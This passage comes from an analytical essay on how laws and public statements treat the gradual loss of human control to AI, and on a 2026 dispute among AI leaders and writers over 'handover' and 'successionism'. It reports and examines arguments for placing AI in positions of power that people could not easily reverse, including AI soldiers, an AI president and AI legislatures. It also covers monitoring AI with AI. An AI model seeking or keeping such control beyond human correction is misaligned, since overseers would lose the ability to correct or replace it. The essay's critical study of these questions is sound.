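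The independent experts who led the drafting want the European Commission to interpret this condition strictly. They wrote the chapter assuming it would bind only 5 to 15 companies. But they recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would give others a chance to propose a fifth specified risk.

A risk can qualify under the European code even if it develops slowly. Speed and difficulty of reversal are contributing characteristics, which can strengthen a case but aren't essential. Under the code's recitals, companies should take current adoption rates into account when they identify risks. Companies normally have to set measurable levels of capability for each risk, but for risks outside the four specified in the code, they may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

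A gradual loss of human relevance could qualify under the European code, but a company would have to identify its own product as a source of the loss, and then either explain why the risk was acceptable or hold the product back. Few companies would do this voluntarily. The EU's AI Office and its scientific panel could apply some pressure, because companies must consider relevant information that these bodies send them or publish.

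The code's rules on reporting serious incidents suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. A signatory has ten days to report a death that its model led to, even indirectly, so the failure in the thirty hospitals would probably count. The report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best estimates of them, and the chain of events behind it. Even approximate dates would be hard to give for a decline in skill over twenty years.

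### Another meaning of "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" differently from the European code. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The two systemic risks are effects on labour markets and risks to human autonomy. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation come under malicious use, and loss of control comes under malfunctions, so the report classes none of the European code's four specified systemic risks as systemic.

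Governments asked for this series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for this report. The writing group includes Kasirzadeh, *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author Raymond Douglas, and Davidson, one of that paper's most thorough critics. The group had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

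The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report is narrower than the previous one. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but it still covers the loss of jobs and autonomy. This gives some support to anyone arguing in Europe that these losses are specific to the most advanced models.

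Bengio and colleagues include both risks that have already caused documented harm and more uncertain ones that could be severe, so inclusion in the report does not mean a risk is certain or catastrophic. The evidence on jobs is mixed. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues find signs of lower demand for writing and translation and higher demand for skills such as machine-learning programming. Newer research finds no significant effect on total employment so far, though junior software engineers and customer service agents may already be affected.

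On autonomy, the report finds that using AI may change how people practise and keep up their skills, which concerns enfeeblement more than disempowerment. None of these findings shows that people are permanently losing their say over society. The report dates from February 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so its employment figures describe 2025 better than they describe late 2026.

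### A petition and an encyclical

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control alongside extinction among the concerns about AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

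These conditions address some of the concerns better than others. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable even if it would leave everyone without work. Only the condition about public support would then protect people from obsolescence, and it would do little if they already believed it was right for AI to replace them.

People could also sign the statement for different reasons, because its list of concerns runs from obsolescence to extinction. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, which is evidence against the charge that such concerns belong to one political side. But a signature does not show which concern persuaded the signer, so the statement cannot be used to measure how many people consider the loss of dignity a danger comparable to extinction.

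Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, warns of new forms of dehumanisation. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

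Catholic teaching holds that people have dignity because God created them in his image. A cleverer machine cannot take that dignity away, but people can forget it and treat one another as if they lacked it. Dehumanisation is therefore a wrong that people commit, whatever AI can do. Leibo and colleagues reach a similar position without appealing to God.

The anniversary also suggests how moral language can become law. A court can enforce a limit on working hours, a minimum wage or a ban on employing children more easily than a general demand to respect workers' dignity, because an inspector can check hours, pay and ages. Nobody has yet worked out equivalent rules for human standing in an economy run by AI.

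| Text | Loss named | Term used | Threshold | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death, serious injury, damage to or loss of property | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Binding |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | The same, excluding falls in share value | Catastrophic risk | The same | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Four specified risks, plus any that companies identify | Systemic risk | No number; specific to advanced capabilities, with a large market impact that can spread | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
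| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Harm to jobs and human autonomy, among others | Systemic risks | None | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom, dignity and control, extinction | Concerns | None | None |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Harm to the human person | Dehumanisation | None | None in civil law; teaching authority in the Catholic Church |

### Why regulators want an event and a culprit

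The texts that name these losses most explicitly impose no duties on companies. A petition can mention dignity without defining it because no one will be fined for getting the definition wrong. But in California and New York, companies' legal duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Companies must assess the risk, publish their methods, report incidents and avoid any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk".

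If the definition included the devaluation of humanity and a company declared that its new model posed little risk of it, a court would have to decide whether the statement was false. Honest experts could easily disagree about that, and under New York's law the penalty could be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, but if people lose their influence over twenty years, nobody can say when the 72 hours begin.

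Regulators also need someone to hold responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for AI harms is spread among those who develop models and those who build, deploy and use applications. If one developer withdrew its model, employers would buy a rival's, so that developer could not prevent the loss of human relevance even if ordered to.

Other laws may be better suited to parts of the problem. Governments can protect jobs through employment law, limit corporate power through competition law and redistribute money through taxes. New York's act leaves companies' duties under other laws intact. If a safety statute doesn't mention a particular loss, that is therefore weak evidence that legislators consider the loss unimportant.

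But those other laws divide the problem among separate offices. A labour ministry monitors employment, an education ministry monitors skills, and an electoral commission checks that votes are counted properly. Each might report a tolerable decline while people lose influence in all three areas at once, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Bengio and colleagues observe that private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". These features make legislation more necessary, but they are also largely the ones that keep slow harms out of the statutes.

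Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench useless rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. If people lose power gradually, delay also makes a law harder to pass, because those who would demand it have less influence each year.

Governments already regulate some slow harms without identifying who caused each injury. For example, they measure air pollution and limit what every car emits, even though no inspector can name the car that gave a particular child asthma. This works because researchers have linked a measurable quantity to the harm. Human relevance could also be measured, perhaps by the share of a state's revenue that comes from taxes on wages, but there is no agreed safe level, and nobody has shown how much any AI model changes it.

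It therefore seems more practical to require a public body to measure these losses than to add them to the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office could begin in its annual report, and Europe's AI Office could ask companies which tasks their customers have stopped giving to people. Both could publish the figures without first proving that a particular model caused the decline.

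## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies argued in public about whether people should eventually leave society's most important decisions to AI. Almost everyone who spoke on the record was against it, so much of the argument was about who secretly favoured it. The dispute is therefore useful for checking whether "successionism" and "handover" describe views people hold or views their opponents attribute to them.

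### Altman and Wang on human control

The dispute began in August, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that people should "deeply control the future". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* suggests that he was alluding to Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Altman agreed with it and declared OpenAI to be on "Team Humanity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wanted to avoid both humanity losing control of the future to AI and one company or person using a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else.

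TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes Altman as saying that people could cede control "intentionally or accidentally" to far more capable systems and then be unable to recover it. His objection therefore covers a deliberate, well-meant handover as well as a rogue AI.

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports an early November post in which Altman said that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress. In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, this commits OpenAI to not building some systems.

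Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang criticised as lazy the industry's view that superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only problem left to solve. He wanted AI that gives all humans more agency.

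He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. His hope therefore depends on the industry leaving what he called its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

### What Axios reported

On 25 November, Madison Mills of Axios (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives were resisting the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told her that this was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

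The evidence for what Anthropic's staff believe comes from unnamed people "familiar with internal discussions". They said that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills does not say how many employees this means, and she quotes none of them. The reported consensus also combines a prediction ("will") with a value judgment ("should"), and an employee who expects people to lose control and dreads it could agree with the prediction alone.

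An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", said it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

Ball had already named this expectation in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money, and do it better than rivals whose staff work alongside AI. If human managers only slow such a company down, its owners have a strong reason to give the AI systems control. Once this happens throughout the economy, markets may serve machines as much as people. Ball thinks humans might then live very well,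 they might all become powerless, or a few might hold power over the rest. The "consensus" is that human primacy ends in all three cases. Kulveit and colleagues predict much the same, but they wrote their paper as a warning, so people can agree with the forecast without wanting it to come true.

Mills also collected statements by Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would one day lead research groups and order humans around. In an essay that year, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". In his November post, Altman rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI considers worth rewarding, so he was very probably answering that passage. But Mills reports Amodei's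 view that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

The most striking evidence is an old Anthropic slide, made public during a lawsuit, that contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's critical article *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes it to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and gives the full wording. The phrase appears in brackets in a question about what the company's vision should be in 5, 10 and 15 years, and "15" is followed by "(=infinity!?)". That reads more like a discussion prompt, perhaps half a joke, than a policy, but it does show that someone senior had the idea in mind.

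### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

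He then distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His view of such automation is mixed. He thinks it could save many lives, but that it might be wise to slow some uses that destroy jobs quickly, to be careful about trusting AI with safety research, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors. He adds that people may prefer to keep some activities for themselves even when a machine does them better.

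The distinction between automating a task and governing is clear at the extremes, as with a self-driving taxi and an AI that writes a country's laws, but one can grow into the other. Suppose a finance ministry uses AI to check tax returns, then to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, and then to negotiate it with the other ministries' AI systems. Each step automates a task, but by the end the minister may be signing a budget that nobody in the ministry could have written or could confidently change. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, says the industry finds it increasingly hard to keep the two questions apart.

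AI research is the most important borderline case, and Amodei treats it as one. He said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the limit should be, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to its stock-market filing. The article also says that he did not address his earlier remarks, which is true of those about safety-critical decisions and research groups but not of one about weapons. He had said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, and he replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its current models be used for them.

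The critic in Obsolete complains instead that Amodei would bring in democratic control too late. Nobody voted on whether to build machines that could replace human labour. Amodei has said that governments might contribute to the principles Claude follows, but not yet, because legislatures are slow, and that joint oversight by several democracies would be "the work of years". He has also written that the AI he has in mind could exist as soon as next year. This is a serious objection to how companies make decisions, but it does not show that Amodei wants AI to govern, because a small group of people can take a decision away from the public without giving it to a machine.

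### "The Plan is No Plan"

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), sided with Amodei on the facts in December. He found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public, and doubted that the old slide ever had full company approval. He also suspected, without offering proof, that "top AI executives" in the Axios report mostly meant OpenAI.

But he thinks the denials don't address the main problem. Every plan he knows of for building superintelligence either hands it power, is worse than doing so, or is too unstable to last. The only alternative he accepts is not to build it. In his view, most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, but these leaders have nothing better to offer and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan".

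Some of the researchers he discusses do reject handover. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, denies that the silent consensus exists. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. He would keep well-behaved systems far enough ahead to stop misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. This needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon is more fatalistic. He writes that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that gave more of themselves to machines have been the ones that succeeded.

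Mowshowitz's argument depends on his not having found a better plan, which is weaker than showing that none exists. Altman's condition, that developers should not train a system they can't show to be controllable, might be a better plan. We could judge how seriously to take it by whether OpenAI ever abandons a profitable training run because its case for human control was too weak.

### Scott Alexander's case for handover

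The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a version of handover in October, in an essay called *Against Against Handover* on his site Astral Codex Ten. He complained that critics confuse successionism with "handoverism". He defines successionism as the view that AI should take over even if it kills humans or tramples on their interests, and he calls this very bad. Handoverism, in his terms, is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests well, which he finds plausible.

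Alexander defines successionism more narrowly than Laine, whose definition doesn't depend on people's reasons for wanting AI to steer the future. So Laine counts a sufficiently complete handover as a form of successionism, while Alexander considers it the opposite.

Alexander regards the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely than people do, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that those who disagree have a nationalist picture of politics, in which the point of having a leader is to see one of your own kind in charge.

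The comparison leaves out who has the power to replace the robots. The council can replace a robot that misses your street, but a robot legislature that passes bad laws would have to authorise its own replacement. Alexander's five concrete proposals, ordered from weakest to strongest, deal with this problem to different degrees, and the first three already show how the argument grows.

Alexander begins with soldiers. He argues that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail because they need workers to run the economy and troops to enforce their orders, and most workers and troops believe in democracy. AI could replace both. If robot soldiers obey the president, the president can stage a coup, and if they need joint orders from the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs, those people can divide the country among themselves. Requiring half the voters to approve each order with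 a private digital key seems unworkable, so Alexander would build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group.

Ball starts from the same premise in *These Parchment Barriers*, published in September, but concludes that no amount of growth or scientific progress would be worth the loss of freedom that could follow. Alexander concludes that something else must protect democracy, since human soldiers no longer will.

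Alexander says that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, while a dictator has to win only once. Hypothetically, if whoever controls the army has a 1% chance each year of seizing power for good, the chance that it happens within a century is 63%. A one-time 10% chance of building AI soldiers with the wrong loyalties would be a smaller risk over any period longer than about eleven years. But if engineers keep updating the soldiers, or hackers can reach them, that risk also recurs, and the advantage may disappear.

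An AI loyal to democracy must also judge what democracy is. Alexander calls the proposal "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army might be less ambitious than those generals, but it would still have to decide whether a government that postponed an election during an emergency had violated the constitution.

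He next proposes an AI president. If incorruptible machines guard a democracy whose politicians win office with AI-written propaganda and then enrich their friends, he asks, why not elect one of the machines? He imagines a 2028 election between four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", which is smarter than all of them, cannot lie, has no self-interest and shares your opinions. He asks whether you would vote for someone worse because the best candidate is a machine.

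Many people would vote for Claude 10 as described, but no voter could know that the description was true, because a system with a hidden flaw would give the same speeches. Still, an elected president has a term of office. If the soldiers from the first proposal made sure that Claude 10 left office after losing an election, people could undo the handover.

In Alexander's "Parliament of Angels", every citizen has an AI representative that learns their political preferences, for example through essays or a questionnaire. It then votes as they would if they were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating. Citizens can override it whenever they like. Amodei supports something close to this, and his post quotes his own essay on using AI to combine citizens' opinions, resolve conflicts and find compromises. But he wants people to make the final decision, whereas in Alexander's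 parliament they make it only when they choose to step in. The right to override could matter less each year as people come to trust their representatives and stop using it.

### Can a handover that benefits people still be a loss?

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein devised a thought experiment about a permanent handover that its supporters sincerely mean to help people, and that does help them. Americans can press a red button that makes China the unrivalled superpower, so far ahead that Americans barely understand what is happening at the frontier of science or geopolitics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment and a life of ease without work. They can never reverse the decision. Klein suggests that the optimists in Silicon Valley are offering everyone this bargain, with AI in China's place.

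Anyone who would refuse to press the button believes that control has value apart from its results. To them, a permanent AI government would be the loss that critics fear, even if it were kind. Amodei's argument about autocracy supports the same conclusion, since it applies even if the autocrat rules well. The critic in Obsolete accepts that individuals might hand particular decisions to machines that decide better, but sees a vast difference between that and a tiny group of technologists deciding for everyone, permanently. People born later will not have agreed to it either.

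Even someone who does not value self-government for its own sake could object that people who came to regret a permanent arrangement could not change it.

Alexander could answer that Klein's example relies on the feeling Alexander wants us to question. China is a rival with its own interests, while Alexander's AI has no interest except in serving people. Part of the reluctance to press the button may also be national pride. He could add that most citizens would be giving up little, because their current share of power is very small and often disappointing.

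A stronger reply compares handover with the alternative. If AI makes a permanent human dictatorship likely, people who refuse to build AI soldiers loyal to democracy might lose their self-government altogether. Societies already bind themselves permanently to stay free. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans think this surrenders their self-government.

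*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), the guest post that makes Forethought's case for handover, makes a bolder proposal. It would give AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Because the AI would keep revising its values, people would be less likely to get stuck with a mistake. But they would depend on the AI to notice and correct the mistake, and anyone who disagreed with its conclusions would have no remedy.

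So the answer depends on what people give up. They can't dismiss a permanent guard over elections, but they can still choose and change their goals, a freedom they would lose under a permanent ruler. People who install such a ruler with good intentions are less blameworthy than conquerors, but their intentions don't restore the power that people lose.

### Torres and the posthuman alternative

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" misleads by making guilty people look harmless. Alexander fears almost the opposite, that the word makes harmless people look guilty.

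Torres divides those who would accept the end of our species into two groups. AI successionists want to build separate machines that displace us. The others reject this and want *posthumans*, transformed versions of ourselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers. If journalists write only about the successionists, readers will think everyone else in Silicon Valley wants ordinary human beings to continue.

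Most definitions of successionism exclude a person who wants uploaded humans to inherit the future and biological humans to die out, although the result could be just as bad for anyone who isn't uploaded. Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't cover this loss either, because he counts uploaded descendants as part of "humanity".

Torres then gives Altman and Amodei as examples of people who hold the view. Altman has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Amodei has written that AI might allow people to "radically modify human biology", and that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he adds that this carries risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but argues that it would die out anyway,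 because powerful posthumans would have no use for ordinary people who consumed resources the posthumans wanted. Torres considers it totally implausible that the two groups would coexist for long.

That is a prediction about posthumans, and it may be correct. It resembles Critch's argument about an economy that no longer needs people. But Amodei could disagree with the prediction and sincerely want both kinds of people to flourish. Even if he knowingly accepted a risk to humanity, that would not mean he wanted the harm to happen. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, also by Torres, is more careful in one place, saying only that both men believe, "it seems", that superintelligence is the way to become digital posthumans.

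In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres applies the same method to Alexander, who had written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave us in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Many readers took this as a preference for human disempowerment, and Torres takes it as support for extinction. But Alexander had said explicitly that killing humans or ignoring their interests would be very bad. Torres makes a better point in objecting that such plans describe a future built *for* people and not *with* them. Torres also claims, without citing a survey, that practically all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose rule by superintelligence. The majority opposed may well be very large.

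Elon Musk's view is harder to classify. In October he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Torres reports that Ball and the AI critic Gary Marcus both read the post as saying that machines should replace us. That would be a big change in Musk's position, since he says Larry Page called him a speciesist. Musk sounds approving in the post, but he does not say that humans should disappear, and he has also supported technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

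### Is the category too political?

Critics of the category can find much to cite in the dispute. Amodei accused some of his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei on this, although he disagrees strongly with Anthropic about the welfare of AI systems.

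Altman's language gives the charge some support. He said that AI has "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer means that people lose all control over the future. According to Mills, other leaders were privately annoyed by talk of handing over decisions because it was adding to a public backlash. Wang did list things that Meta had done, including delaying its Muse model for months. But his list also included a safety accord that all of Meta's competitors had signed, and a step that Mark Zuckerberg had only proposed, which was for every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers.

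Amodei also had commercial reasons to speak. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that the company's shares fell below their initial price on the day Amodei posted.

Even philosophical defences of humanity attract this suspicion. In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball defended "human chauvinism", his term for the view that the world should remain a human conversation even if AI joins it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in a conservative student magazine, agrees that humans should stay in charge. But it objects that Ball has no account of virtue, and that his remedies, such as restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, could give a monopoly to a handful of companies, presumably including his employer. The second objection is awkward for Ball because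 he had himself called concentrated power the most serious long-run risk.

The dispute also has political associations. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares plans for a posthuman species with twentieth-century eugenics. Torres also discusses the investor Peter Thiel, a prominent figure on the American right, who hesitated for a long time before saying yes when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Turner's conservative essay *Into What Anthropology?* traces the movement to speed up AI back to the reactionary philosopher Nick Land, and places the AI safety movement on the left, as another version of the same mistake. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #189* that opponents were attacking everyone connected with AI safety to polarise opinion against them.

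Religious opposition does not follow party lines either. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the Earth, and the pope's encyclical defends human dignity on similar grounds. Supporters of handover are mixed too. Klein describes a whistleblower, Jacob Coxon, who warned on television that AI might destroy humanity, then told his host that he believed in the utopia AI's builders promise, with no jobs and a high income for everyone.

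People on several sides use these words to attack their opponents, but the concern is not limited to one side. A label can also refer to something real even when people misuse it. In the 1950s, American politicians falsely called many people communists, though there were also real communists. The sensible response is to ask what evidence supports each use of the word.

| Who | View ascribed to them | Evidence |
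|---|---|---|
| Faggella | A worthy AI should succeed humanity | His own statements |
| Alexander | Aligned AI in control could serve human interests | His own essay, which calls this plausible |
| Bentham's Bulldog | People should hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI | Own essay |
| Some Anthropic employees | People will, and often should, hand authority to AI | Unnamed sources |
| Amodei | AI should govern | Others' reading of his remarks; he denies it |
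| Musk | Machines should replace humans | Others' reading of an ambiguous post |
| Altman and Amodei | Posthumans should replace our species | Torres's inference from remarks about enhancement and uploading |

Only the first three rows describe views that people have stated as their own. These rows show that successionism and support for handover both exist, but they include nobody who runs a leading AI company. The leaders of those companies, who are the most powerful people in the dispute, appear in the table only through views that others have attributed to them.

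One good reason to keep people's names and motives out of a list of risks is that an assessor who wanted to know whether Anthropic's staff were successionists would have to rely on rumours. It is much easier to find out which decisions a government has given to an AI system, who can overrule the system, and when anybody last did. Mowshowitz mentions a similar proposal from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, for governments to require reports on how much of the relevant work companies have already automated. Altman, Amodei and Alexander could all support that without agreeing about who ought to be in charge.
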